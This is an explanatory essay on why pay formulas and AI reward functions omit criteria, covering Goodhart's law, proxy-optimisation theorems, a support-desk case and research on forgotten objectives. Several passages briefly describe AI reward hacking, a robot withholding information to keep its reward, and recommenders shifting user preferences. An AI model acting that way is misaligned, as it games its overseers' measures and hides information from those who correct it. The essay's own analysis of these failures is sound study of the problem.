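# Why goal specifications leave out important criteria: ignorance, measurement difficulty, lack of care and legal barriers

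## What a goal specification leaves out, and what that costs

A goal specification is the written or coded objective that determines an agent's reward, such as a pay formula, a sales target, or the reward function that scores what an AI system does. The designer (economists say "principal") is the person or organisation that sets the specification, and the agent is the worker, firm or AI system that acts under it. A criterion is anything that matters to how good the result is. Most specifications contain only some of the criteria, and an omitted criterion is one that has no effect on the reward. The harm from an omission depends largely on optimisation pressure, meaning how hard the agent works on the things that do affect the reward.

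In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth describes a university department that wants successful research and counts publications. The count is a proxy, a quantity that the designer measures and rewards in place of what they want. At first, more publications go with better research. But staff have limited time, and an unoriginal paper counts as much as an original one, so the department starts sending journals many variations on one paper. The number of publications keeps rising while the research gets worse.

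The systems that rank videos, articles and posts for a platform's users are an AI example. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) point out that these systems often pursue engagement metrics computed from user behaviour, while what people value in a feed includes truthfulness and time well spent. In Imbue's podcast interview *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT*, Hadfield-Menell said that in the first generation of these systems, billions of decisions went into predicting what people would click on, but only one went into choosing clicks as the goal.

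The general form of this pattern is Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. Keith Hoskin later reformulated it, and Marilyn Strathern popularised it (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*).

### Bad measures and partial measures

A proxy can be an inaccurate measure of everything the department wants from a paper, such as the quality mark a head of department gives each paper after skimming it. A publication count is nearly exact, but it covers only one part of what the department wants.

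When people select for high scores on a bad measure, the outcome depends on how its errors are distributed and how they relate to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ the discrepancy, and study G among the cases where M exceeds a rising threshold m. If both quantities follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the expected goal keeps growing in proportion to m, an outcome they call benign, even though the correlation between M and G among the selected cases shrinks to zero. For example, if the goal has four times the variance of the discrepancy and the two are unrelated, each extra point on the proxy adds about 0.8 points to the expected goal. The outcome is much worse in their "strong" case, where the discrepancy has a heavy tail (enormous errors are not all that rare) and large errors tend to go with low values of the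 goal. The expected goal then falls towards its minimum as m rises.

A partial measure goes wrong for a different reason, which more accurate measurement does not fix. An error-free count of papers still leaves out originality, so an agent that is judged by the count and short of time will spend less time on originality. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), which reports experiments with nine deliberately faulty reward functions, includes a related fault called misweighting, in which the reward and the goal contain the same criteria but give them different relative importance. Omitting a criterion is the extreme case, in which its weight is zero.

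### What happens to the omitted criteria

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modeled the partial measure. The state of the world is a list of L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L), each of them a criterion the designer cares about. Attribute i cannot fall below a floor bᵢ. The designer's true utility U(s) and the resource function C(s) both rise whenever any attribute rises. Only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, so all the attributes draw on one shared budget. The reward depends on J of the attributes, with J smaller than L, and rises with each of them. The agent moves the world, by any route, towards the highest reward the budget allows.

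By Theorem 1, if the state converges to a final state z, then every attribute k that the reward omits ends at its minimum, zₖ = bₖ. To see why, suppose some omitted attribute were still above its minimum at z. The agent could lower it slightly without losing any reward and use the freed resource to raise an attribute that the reward mentions. This would increase the reward, so z cannot be the final state.

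Their example is a recommendation feed with four attributes: advertising revenue (A), quality of engagement (B), diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility is A + B + C + D, and the squares of the four may sum to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and the space on the screen. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers reward only A and B. Suppose, for illustration, that the feed starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the agent raises A and B together while lowering C and D equally.

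| State (A, B, C, D) | Reward (A + B) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4) | 6 | 18.8 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (6, 6, 3.7, 3.7) | 12 | 19.5 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises from 16 to 20, the most that the budget permits, and then falls to 14.1. The worst stretch is the last, where the agent gains about 0.14 of reward and lowers utility by nearly 2 points. An agent that drew more on D than on C would reach a lower peak but end at the same utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the reward in their own version and found that each pair eventually left utility below its starting level.

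Theorem 1 does not by itself imply a loss, since a state with some attributes at their floor may still be a good one. Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the loss is certain and has no limit. Call optimisation u-costly if driving the reward to its upper limit leaves true utility at or below u. The theorem is an equivalence between two statements:

- For every level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact.
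- For every level u, every continuous and strictly increasing reward on J < L attributes, and every unmentioned attribute k, there is a number B such that optimisation is u-costly whenever bₖ < B.

Compact means closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction either takes more resources than are available or brings utility below u. Diminishing returns guarantee this if utility and resource use are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and the resources needed per unit of increase in any attribute never fall close to zero. The other condition, the low floor, is that at least one omitted criterion must be able to get very bad.

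An example of Neth's shows the unlimited loss, which the feed example does not. The feed's budget squares the attributes, so negative values would use up budget too, and the agent has no reason to push C or D below zero. In Neth's example, utility is x + y, the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the reward includes only x. With a floor of zero, the agent finishes at about (4.25, 0), where utility is 4.25. With a floor of −10, it finishes near (4.32, −10), where utility is about −5.7. Lowering the floor further reduces utility by almost exactly the same amount.

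Neth uses the same example to argue that Theorem 2 does not explain ordinary proxy failure. Someone who starts at (2, 2), with utility 4, and faces a floor of zero ends up slightly better off, because the floor stops the damage. Compactness also rules out any utility function with a worst possible value, but proxies can fail even when there is a limit to how bad things get. He proposes comparing outcomes with the status quo instead. If some omitted criterion is now above its floor, and every possible state with that criterion at its floor is worse than the present one, then by Theorem 1 an agent that converges must end in a worse state than the present one.

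This version seems more useful for judging a pay scheme or a reward function, where damage usually has some limit. The designer can work out the highest utility possible when all the omitted criteria are at their worst. In the feed example, that is 14.1, compared with 16 at the start, so a loss is certain if the agent drives the omitted criteria that far. If the feed had started at (1, 1, 5, 5), with utility 12, the same agent with the same reward would have done better than doing nothing.

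Including every criterion in the reward is not enough either. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) extended the model to rewards that include all L attributes but trade them off at the wrong rates. For example, an AI system that runs a restaurant might be rewarded for both meals served and customer satisfaction. Some rewards that increase with both still reach their maximum where satisfaction is sacrificed completely. The same can happen with the feed. The reward 7A + 7B + C + D includes all four attributes, but its maximum is at (7, 7, 1, 1), where utility is 16, the same as before optimisation. Cross and colleagues prove only that such rewards exist, and they say they have no estimate of how likely training is to produce one.

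### Why early results mislead

At the start of the feed example, gaining one more unit of A means losing a seventh of a unit of C. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the exchange is one for one, and at (7, 7, 1, 1) gaining one unit of A means losing seven units of C. The reward rises throughout, so it gives no sign of when the trade stops being worth making. If a pilot ended before true utility peaked, the reward and true utility would rise together, and a careful designer who had measured both would conclude that the proxy works.

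Utility rises at first because the designers rewarded what was scarce. If they had started from the same feed but rewarded C and D, which it already has plenty of, utility would have fallen from the first step. Designers tend to write targets for whatever they feel short of, so I expect the misleading early gain to be more common than an immediate fall.

 

AI training follows a similar course. Developers of language models build a proxy reward from human annotations, labels by other AI systems or programmatic checks. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high proxy score goes with real quality early in training, but this link breaks later as the model produces more outputs whose scores depend mostly on superficial signs of quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small numerical example in which the faulty proxy gives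 high scores to poor outputs that are rare at first. True reward rises from about 0.31 to about 0.67 under moderate optimisation pressure, then falls to about 0.40 under strong pressure. The example is calculated from a handful of outputs, without training a network, but it shows how errors in the scores of rare outputs hardly matter until the optimiser makes those outputs common.

The agent's strength matters as well as the time it has had to optimize. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that even a crude proxy can improve on present performance if the agent is weak enough, but that a sufficiently capable agent brings about catastrophe unless the proxy is astronomically detailed. A good record with a weak agent is therefore poor evidence about how a strong agent will perform with the same reward. Designers can't use Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems to predict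 when performance will peak, because the theorems describe the limit and not how fast an agent approaches it. To find the peak, a designer needs a held-out measure, which is a measurement of the result that is used only as a check and never as part of the reward, and has to keep taking it after the pilot ends.

### When an omission does no harm

Every specification omits a great deal, and much of it never causes trouble, in some cases because the omitted criteria do not compete for the agent's resources. If the department also wants its papers in a free public archive, and uploading one takes a minute, the pressure to publish more gives staff almost no reason to skip the upload. The model excludes such cases by assumption, since every attribute in it uses some of the budget.

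Other criteria move with the proxy, so the agent cannot easily raise one without the other. This protection is weaker than it looks because, as Neth notes, a correlation may hold before anyone optimises and vanish once someone does. A designer who relies on one therefore needs a reason why the two must go together, beyond their having done so in the past. Neth also gives a case where the omitted criterion competes with the rewarded one and the omission is still harmless. With utility x + 2y, a budget of x + y ≤ 5 and a reward for y alone, the agent rightly gives up x entirely, because a unit of y is always worth twice as much as a unit of x.

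Finally, something outside the specification may protect the criterion, such as a law, a professional code or an inspector. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the unmentioned attributes keep their starting values, and the reward values the mentioned ones as the designer does, every gain in reward is an equal gain in utility. The protection has a price, though. Hold C and D at 7 in the feed and the remaining budget is just enough for A and B to stay at 1, so nothing gets worse and nothing gets better. A minimum of 5 for each would lead the same agent to (5, 5, 5, 5), the best state there is. Somebody has to observe C and D to enforce either rule, which is often the very thing that the designer could not do. (Revising the reward as the agent goes along is another way out that they study.)

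### Why criteria go missing

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume the gap between J and L in their model, and they compare it to an incomplete contract, an agreement with no provision for some of the cases that matter. Contracts have gaps because of unintended errors, trouble with enforcement, and the cost of thinking and drafting. For AI, they name designer error, hard-to-measure value and engineering cost as the corresponding causes. The designer in their model values every attribute and faces no legal limits, so the comparison doesn't cover lack of care or legal barriers.

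Ignorance means that nobody thought of the criterion. The talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* raises the possibility that a designer tells a robot to clean a room without imagining that it might find a house of cards there. Measurement difficulty means that the designer knows of the criterion but has no good way to quantify it, as with passenger comfort in a self-driving car. Lack of care means that the criterion matters to customers, workers or the public, but the designer has no stake in it. A legal barrier means that the designer would use the information, but the law forbids collecting it or acting on it.

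## Four causes of omission and how to tell them apart

A designer who discovers a missing criterion will often want to add it to the reward at once. For some causes this is impossible, and for others it does not help. To find the cause, take one omitted criterion at a time and answer these questions in order, stopping at the first one that yields a cause:

1. Did anyone with power over the specification know of the criterion? If not, the cause is ignorance.
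2. May the designer lawfully measure it and use it? If not, the cause is a legal barrier.
3. Would the designer have included it if measuring it were free? If not, the cause is probably lack of care.
4. Is the cost or the noise of measuring it the obstacle? If so, the cause is measurement difficulty. If not, something else explains the omission.

The first thing to check is whether the designer knew about the criterion, because nobody can be indifferent to a criterion they have never heard of. Legal barriers come before lack of care because an outsider can look up the law, but nobody can observe what a designer would have done if measuring had been easy. The drawback of this order is that a legal barrier can hide a lack of care, since an employer legally barred from collecting a fact never has to show whether it would have used it.

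### Evidence for each answer

Minutes, emails, complaint logs and rejected drafts are the usual evidence of what a designer knew. Rejected drafts are the best of these, since someone who crossed out a criterion must have known of it, and the comments beside it may give the reason. A criterion's absence from the records is weaker evidence, because the people with access to records are often the same people who can remove, hide or obscure them. The teaching notes *From Metadata to Missing Data* quote the artist Mimi Onuoha making this point about data sets.

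Whether ignorance explains an omission also depends on when the question is asked. Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* distinguishes people who misunderstood a situation from the start, those whose understanding was right but went out of date, and those whose own intervention changed the situation. A designer may have had no way of knowing about a criterion when writing the specification but learn of it a year later. If the criterion is still missing after that, ignorance no longer explains why, and whoever is diagnosing the omission has to go on to the other questions.

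Legal advice is useful evidence only if it is specific. The law may let an employer collect a fact but not act on it, so the advice has to address both collecting it and acting on it. Written advice from before the specification took effect is stronger evidence than a manager's later recollection that the lawyers would never have agreed.

The most telling evidence of a lack of care is data the designer already has. If a company records something for another purpose, measuring it costs almost nothing, so cost can't be why the reward leaves it out. Figures such as a supplier's quote or the results of a pilot can show whether cost or noise was the reason. Comparing the missing criterion with those the specification includes also helps. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation feed where engagement quality and content diversity are both non-trivial and costly to measure.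 The designers reward engagement quality but leave out diversity, so the cost of measurement doesn't explain the choice.

Most of this evidence is easier to record at the time than to recover afterwards. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes a standard document for AI systems that learn by trial and error from a reward. Designers list the metrics in the reward signal, their reasons for choosing them, and the metrics they use only for tuning. They also list any metrics that matter for oversight but are not in the reward, and explain why they left them out and why someone must monitor them. The same form would suit a pay scheme. Designers can give flattering reasons for an omission, so a reviewer should still check those reasons against the drafts and the data.

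### A support desk paid per call closed

Suppose the operations director of an internet provider writes a formula that pays support agents $2 for every call they close. Four criteria have no effect on the agents' pay.

A fault in the billing system double-charges about 300 customers every month. Each of them calls, an agent issues a refund and closes the call, and a month later the same customer calls again. The company pays $600 a month for calls that one repair would end. The agents have noticed, but they have no say over the formula and would lose money by reporting the fault. Repeat calls appear nowhere in the director's minutes, drafts or reports, so the cause of the omission is the director's ignorance, even though a dozen people in the building know about the problem.

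The director wanted to pay for solved problems, and in her first draft she paid for nothing else. In a trial, only 8% of callers replied to a text message asking whether their problem was gone, while agents claimed to have solved 97% of problems. She couldn't tell good agents from bad ones with either figure, so she went back to paying for closed calls. She knew of the criterion, the law allowed her to measure it and she tried to include it, so the cause is measurement difficulty.

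The phone system logs callers' time on hold to the second, and the director receives the figures every Monday. According to the minutes, a colleague proposed including them, and she answered that customers on two-year contracts would wait. Since hold time was already being measured, the cause looks like lack of care. She could object that a single agent has little influence on the queue, which depends mostly on how many people are on shift. That justifies leaving hold time out of the agents' pay, but not out of her own targets, which also omit it.

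The last criterion is the agents' stress. The director wanted to send fewer calls to anyone whose wristband readings showed strain. The company's lawyer advised her in writing that their country's law forbids employers from taking such readings from staff, so the cause of this omission is a legal barrier.

| Cause | Missing at the desk | Proxy it produces | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Repeat calls | A measure of what the designer already had in view, such as calls closed | Ask the people who do the work, and follow up surprises in held-out measures |
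| Measurement difficulty | Problems solved | The nearest thing that is easy to count, such as calls closed | Find better proxies, or tie less pay to the count |
| Lack of care | Time on hold | A measure of the designer's own gain, such as labour cost per call | Make the designer bear the cost, through customers, owners or regulators |
| Legal barrier | Staff stress | A lawful stand-in, such as sick days | Protect the criterion directly, for example with guaranteed breaks |

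"Calls closed" appears twice in the table, so the cause cannot be identified from the proxy alone. A wrong diagnosis leads to a useless or harmful remedy. A better phone log would not shorten the queue, because the log is already exact. If the company fined the director for unsolved problems, she would be responsible for a figure she cannot obtain, and she would probably start reporting the agents' 97%.

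In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) suggest remedies for three kinds of measurement difficulty. If an objective has no measurable proxy, they advise splitting it into more concrete parts that have one. A solved problem might become "the connection stayed up for a week" and "the customer did not call again about the same thing", and the second part would also have exposed the billing fault. If the designer can't observe a proxy during training, they suggest replacing it with one of its observable causes. At the desk, this could be whether the agent ran a line test. If agents can game the proxies, they suggest using proxies varied enough that gaming all of them at once would amount to nearly doing the job.

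### How other lists of causes compare

Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of an article from 1975, collects cases in which an organisation pays for one behaviour while hoping for another. He suggests four general causes:

- Fascination with an "objective" criterion. Managers look for simple, quantifiable standards. These may work in highly predictable parts of an organisation, but elsewhere people tend to pursue the standard instead of the goal.
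- Overemphasis on highly visible behaviours. A professor can demonstrate publications more easily than good teaching.
- Hypocrisy. The people who set the reward may be getting what they want, whatever they claim to want.
- Emphasis on morality or equity rather than efficiency. American soldiers in Vietnam went home after a fixed tour, whether or not the war was won. Spreading the risk fairly may have mattered more than the advantage of keeping them there until it was over.

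Kerr's objective criteria and visible behaviours belong mostly under measurement difficulty, although a manager fascinated by numbers might prefer them even if better evidence were easy to get. Hypocrisy goes further than lack of care, because a hypocritical designer wants what the reward produces. Morality and equity come closest to a legal barrier. Kerr's examples include the Americans with Disabilities Act, but also voters' feeling that they ought to vote for somebody, which no law imposes. Kerr doesn't list ignorance, but does expect managers who examine what their firms reward to be surprised by what they find.

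Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's comparison with incomplete contracts draws on Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018). *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* gives a longer list of reasons for gaps in contracts and sets them beside the reasons designers misspecify AI rewards. The last column of the table below adds the nearest of the four causes.

| Why contracts are incomplete | Why AI rewards are misspecified | Nearest cause |
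|---|---|---|
| The parties can't think of every contingency | Designers can't either, so the system has negative side effects | Ignorance |
| Thinking and drafting are costly | Engineering and design are costly | Ignorance, partly by choice |
| Some variables are impossible to describe clearly or to verify to an enforcer | Some learning problems have no known solution | Measurement difficulty |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | Designers plan to revise the reward | None |
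| The parties expect a third party to fill the gaps in a dispute | Designers expect a third party to fill the gaps | None |
| Strategic behaviour | Adversarial blinding and reward preservation | None |

The row on verification extends measurement difficulty to facts that a person can see but not prove. The director could sit beside the agents for a week and learn who solves problems, yet still be unable to defend her judgement in a pay dispute.

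Adversarial blinding means hiding information from a learning system. In one study that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite, a classifier did better on a new kind of data when the training method hid which kind of data each example came from. Reward preservation is strategic behaviour by the agent rather than the designer. A robot that expects a human to rewrite its reward might withhold information to keep the current one.

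The longer list also leaves out lack of care and legal barriers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield count a reward as misaligned if it differs from what any relevant person values, including people other than the designer and the user. But they do not list a designer's indifference to those people as a cause of misspecification.

A legal cause does appear on the list by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, who give five reasons why it can be hard to specify a reward for some part of the world:

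- There may be no defensible ranking of the possible outcomes, or it may be unethical to write one down, as with a user's political views.
- A ranking may exist, but we may not trust the designers to describe it.
- The designer may be unable to enforce the reward, for example if the agent can alter the mechanism that computes it.
- The law may ban the reward.
- The designer may choose to leave something out to keep roles separate, much as judges apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

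Their legal example is the market price of an asset, where deliberately influencing the price may count as market manipulation. The price is public, but the law stops a designer from rewarding an effect on it, whereas the law on stress readings stops the employer from getting the information at all. The question about lawful use therefore has to cover both obtaining information and rewarding effects on what it measures.

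### Deliberate omissions

The four causes don't cover designers who know about a criterion, care about it and could measure it, but deliberately leave it out of the reward. Bernheim and Whinston (1998) argue in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity* that when the parties to a contract can't verify some aspects of performance, it is often best to leave other, verifiable aspects unspecified too.

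The economist Rasmusen summarises two ways in which leaving a term out can help. First, the parties may fear concentrating incentives too heavily on the terms they include. The internet provider could count closed calls and still pay a flat wage, because paying for the count draws effort away from solving problems. Economists' multitask model of pay supports the same advice. Second, an unspecified term can serve as a threat. Suppose the provider hires an outside firm to run the desk and does not promise it a fixed number of calls. If the firm starts closing calls without solving anything, the provider may be unable to prove it in court, but it can send the firm fewer calls, which a contract that fixed the number would prevent.

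Planned revision is a simpler case. It may make sense for the provider to pay a flat wage for the first three months after launching a new router, and write the formula once it knows what goes wrong. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see the same choice in AI, where a designer can release a system now or wait for the information needed to write a better reward. The risk of waiting to improve the reward depends on what the agent can do in the meantime.

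Designers also leave out criteria that other parts of the reward already account for. Shi and Knox draw a diagram of which measured outcomes cause which others, then look for the cheapest set of outcomes to reward. An outcome counts as covered if it is in the set or if all its direct causes are covered. If hold time depended only on the number of calls and the number of agents on shift, a reward that included both could leave hold time out. The method relies on the diagram being right, and an unnoticed cause, such as a billing fault, would be missing from it.

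In all these cases the designer would leave the criterion out even if measuring it were free, so they look like lack of care under the third question. They differ from lack of care in that the designer has protected the criterion in some other way. A real plan to revise has a date and a person responsible for it, and a designer who leaves a gap for a third party can name that party. The director has no such plan or third party for hold time. This evidence matters because an indifferent designer can always claim that the omission was strategic.

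Leaving a criterion out of the reward may not protect it, even when the omission is well meant. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an agent can have an incentive to influence something outside its reward if doing so helps it earn more reward. A recommendation system with no reward for changing people's preferences may still change them, because predictable users are easier to satisfy. They propose training the agent only on the effects of its actions that don't come from changing preferences. This removes the incentive to change them, although the agent may still do so as a side effect.

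### Causes that mix or change

Measurement difficulty can turn into the other causes over time. Sketchplanations' *The McNamara Fallacy* describes a progression that the social scientist Daniel Yankelovich named. People first measure what they can and disregard the rest, then assume the rest is unimportant, and finally conclude that it doesn't exist. The present director knows that she isn't measuring solved problems, but her successor may inherit a dashboard of closed calls and never wonder what it leaves out. Shi and Knox suggest that designers consider redefining an objective if no set of measurable variables captures it. That may be reasonable, but the designer should keep a record of the original objective, or the next person will not know that anything is missing.

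Ignorance can also be partly a choice. Looking for missing criteria takes time and money, and finding them may bring blame. Kerr observes that firms seldom evaluate their new management programmes, and says a major reason is that the staff who would evaluate them are often the ones who introduced them. In experiments, some people turn down even free information about whether their choice will hurt someone else.

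In these cases, it helps to ask how much a search would have cost and who would have been blamed for what it found. If the company could not afford a full search, ignorance is a fair description. But if the director also runs the billing department and turned down a free report on repeat callers, lack of care is the more useful diagnosis, because a search under her control would probably find nothing. Someone with nothing to lose from the result should do the search instead.

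One part of a specification can also make another criterion harder to measure. Kerr describes an insurance company that judged the accuracy of its claims staff by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers protested underpayments but mostly kept quiet about overpayments. The doctor's statement often didn't make clear which of two procedures a patient had received, and writing to ask would have lowered the percentage of claims paid within two days, which was another of the company's standards. New staff soon learned to pay whenever they were in doubt. The insurer presumably knew and cared about overpayment, and nothing in Kerr's account suggests a legal obstacle, so the cause was measurement difficulty. But the speed target added to that difficulty by discouraging staff from asking, and exempting unclear claims from it would have been an easy first step.

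## Criteria nobody thought of

Suppose a hotel manager pays housekeepers a bonus for every room they clean beyond 14 in a shift. The count is accurate, and clean rooms are what the hotel sells. But if she thought only about speed when she wrote the formula, she is unknowingly using the count as a proxy for all of good housekeeping, including safe lifting and locked doors.

Some of what she missed, she may once have known. Perhaps she saw fast work injure housekeepers at her last hotel and didn't recall it while writing the formula. A second attempt at the list could bring it back. Her staff may know other things, for instance that a room takes twice as long to clean on the day a guest checks out, and she can learn these by asking. But suppose a new bathroom spray ruins the taps if people wipe it off too soon, and nobody did so until there was a bonus for speed. No amount of listing would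 have turned that up in advance. (Economists call such limits on memory and foresight bounded rationality when they explain why contracts have gaps.)

Records from before the scheme began are the best guide to whether a missing criterion was forgotten or unforeseeable, because almost any problem seems obvious in hindsight.

### How much people forget

In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) measured how many of their own objectives people can list without help. Participants tried to list every objective that mattered to them in a decision they faced or had recently made. They then read a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked the ones that mattered to them, and matched these with the ones they had already listed. A ticked objective with no match counted as omitted.

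| Decision | Participants | Objectives ticked | Omitted at first | Share omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an MBA programme | 62 | 13.6 | 7.6 | 56% |
| Choosing an executive MBA programme | 70 | 14.3 | 7.7 | 54% |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 7.9 | 53% |

The internship students were making the decision at the time. They had a week to think about their objectives and received a reminder halfway through, but they still left out more than half of them.

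The internship students rated the objectives they had omitted almost as important as those they had listed, with averages of 6.8 and 7.4 on a scale from 1 to 9. An objective that Bond and colleagues had invented as a check scored 2.9. In the first study, 10% of participants failed to list the objective they later ranked highest, and 71% missed at least one of their top five. In the second study, participants ranked the objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which were their own, and the figures were 35% and 79%.

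Even so, people tend to remember what matters most to them. Omitted objectives made up 56% of those ticked in the first study but only 28% of the top five. The method may overstate omissions because ticking a box is easier than thinking of an objective, although participants were anonymous and had little reason to look thorough. It also understates omissions when participants match objectives too generously. One matched a multicultural group of co-workers with the chance to meet senior managers, which made the original list look more complete than it was.

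Bond and colleagues found a similar gap in a company. In 1995, Keeney began helping Seagate Software work out its objectives. A disc-drive maker was assembling the company from about a dozen firms. Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with categories such as customers and society, and sent each a written list to correct. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, and the executives agreed it represented what the company wanted. On average, each executive had named 14 of them, or 36%. Only six had named anything under "contribute to customer value", and only one under "contribute to societal well-being".

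The published counts for each objective imply that three executives picked at random would together have named about 72% of the 39 objectives, and six about 90%. All 12 together named 100% only because the list was made from their answers. Three of the objectives were each named by only one executive, so a thirteenth interview might well have added more.

Bond and colleagues did not test whether the omissions led to worse decisions. A master list contains only criteria that somebody has already thought of, so these figures do not measure how many criteria are unforeseeable.

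### Why a short list looks complete

Experiments with fault trees, diagrams that sort the ways something can go wrong into branches, suggest that a designer can leave out half the criteria without sensing that anything is missing. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, used one for a car that fails to start. Experienced mechanics who saw the full tree imagined 100 such cases and estimated how many belonged to each of seven branches, such as the battery, the fuel system and "all other problems". Another group saw a tree with three of the main branches missing. If those branches had accounted for 40 cases, say, the estimate for "all other problems" should have risen by 40. But *Fault Trees* reports that people were "quite insensitive to what had been left out". They also judged a branch more important when it was split into two, so a pay formula that splits one criterion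 into several lines may look more thorough than it is.

Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested several explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. The main one was availability, meaning that people judge how likely a cause is by how easily it comes to mind, and causes missing from the page don't come to mind easily. In the experiments in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were less biased, but they still did not adjust fully for the missing branches.

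People can often tell why they missed objectives once someone shows them the ones they left out. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) asked students why they had missed many of their own objectives for choosing a poster. About 49% answered that they had thought too narrowly, and 36% that they had not thought hard enough. Data from the earlier studies fit both answers. The researchers sorted the objectives into four categories and found that participants in one study had listed an average of 2.6 objectives in their best category and 0.6 in their worst. If the categories had made no difference, the averages would have been about 1.8 and 1.4.

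### What helps people list more

Showing people sample objectives doesn't seem to help them list their own. Bond and colleagues gave 158 MBA students one of three forms for listing their objectives in choosing a programme. Students with a blank form later recognised, on average, 7.9 objectives that they had missed, while students who saw four sample objectives missed 10.8. Memory researchers have found the same effect with word lists, where seeing some of the words can make it harder to recall the rest. Students whose form was divided into categories listed more objectives than those with the blank form (12.7 compared with 9.2), but they missed the same number as the blank-form group.

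A second attempt worked better, if people believed their first list was incomplete. In another study, 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship and then received one of six requests. Five of the requests began with a warning that people usually list fewer than half of their significant objectives at first, and that the ones they miss are just as important.

| Request | Objectives added | Students who added any |
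|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any more under four category headings | 3.56 | 81% |

The students rated the additions about as highly as their original objectives (7.23 and 7.28 out of 9). They may have rated the additions higher because they had been warned that forgotten objectives matter. The category headings added little to the effect of the warning, and the difference between those two groups could be due to chance.

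Managers often circulate a draft target and ask whether anything is missing. If these results apply to staff as well as students, this is a poor way to find missing criteria. The draft acts as a set of examples, and only a fifth of students added anything when asked a similar question.

### Side effects and gaps in AI objectives

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, gave AI researchers a standard example of an overlooked criterion. A robot has to carry a box across a room, and a vase stands in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot has no reason to go around the vase. The designer knows that people don't want their vases broken, but wasn't thinking of vases when writing the reward. One remedy the paper discusses is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings at all, which would protect objects that nobody had listed. But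 a crude penalty of this kind would also give the robot a reason to stop other people from changing anything.

Language models learn in training to meet many requirements without being told, so a gap in their instructions is often harmless. For example, a developer writing a prompt for a travel assistant might set a friendly tone but forget to ask for reminders about visas. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, wrote prompts that stated only some of them, and checked the outputs against all of them. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for format requirements, but only 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning travellers about the weather. A developer who tries a few typical requests can easily miss conditional requirements, because they apply only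 in particular circumstances.

A model that meets an unstated requirement today may also stop meeting it after an update. When models changed version, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20% in accuracy, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update of GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. These results come from prompts, which instruct a model rather than reward it. They show how often a model meets a missing requirement by default, but not what happens when training rewards the model for something that competes with that requirement.

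Developers also write long specifications of how a model should behave and use them in training. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that where a specification doesn't cover a case or contradicts itself, annotators and training algorithms have to use their own discretion. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such places in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They had AI models write requests in which two values conflict, taking the pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Twelve models answered the requests, and each answer was scored from 0 to 6 on how far it favoured each value. A wide spread of scores suggests that the specification may not settle how to answer the request.

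Five of the models came from OpenAI, which had published its specification, and three AI judges checked their answers against it. A majority of the judges faulted all five answers in 9.7% of the cases where the five models disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of the cases where they disagreed least. Many of the problems in the specification were contradictions or vague wording, and Zhang and colleagues do not count missing criteria separately, but one of their examples clearly shows a missing criterion. A user in a dangerous area asked how to build a weapon for self-defence. All five models refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested lawful ways to stay safe. The judges passed every answer because the specification gave them no basis for preferring a helpful refusal to a bare one.

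This kind of test can miss a criterion that every model neglects in the same way, because their answers will then agree. The judges are also fallible, and any two agreed only about 70% of the time. The idea would still work for a pay scheme. The hotel manager could ask several housekeepers separately what they would do about a "do not disturb" sign near the end of a shift. If their answers differ, she has found something her formula leaves open.

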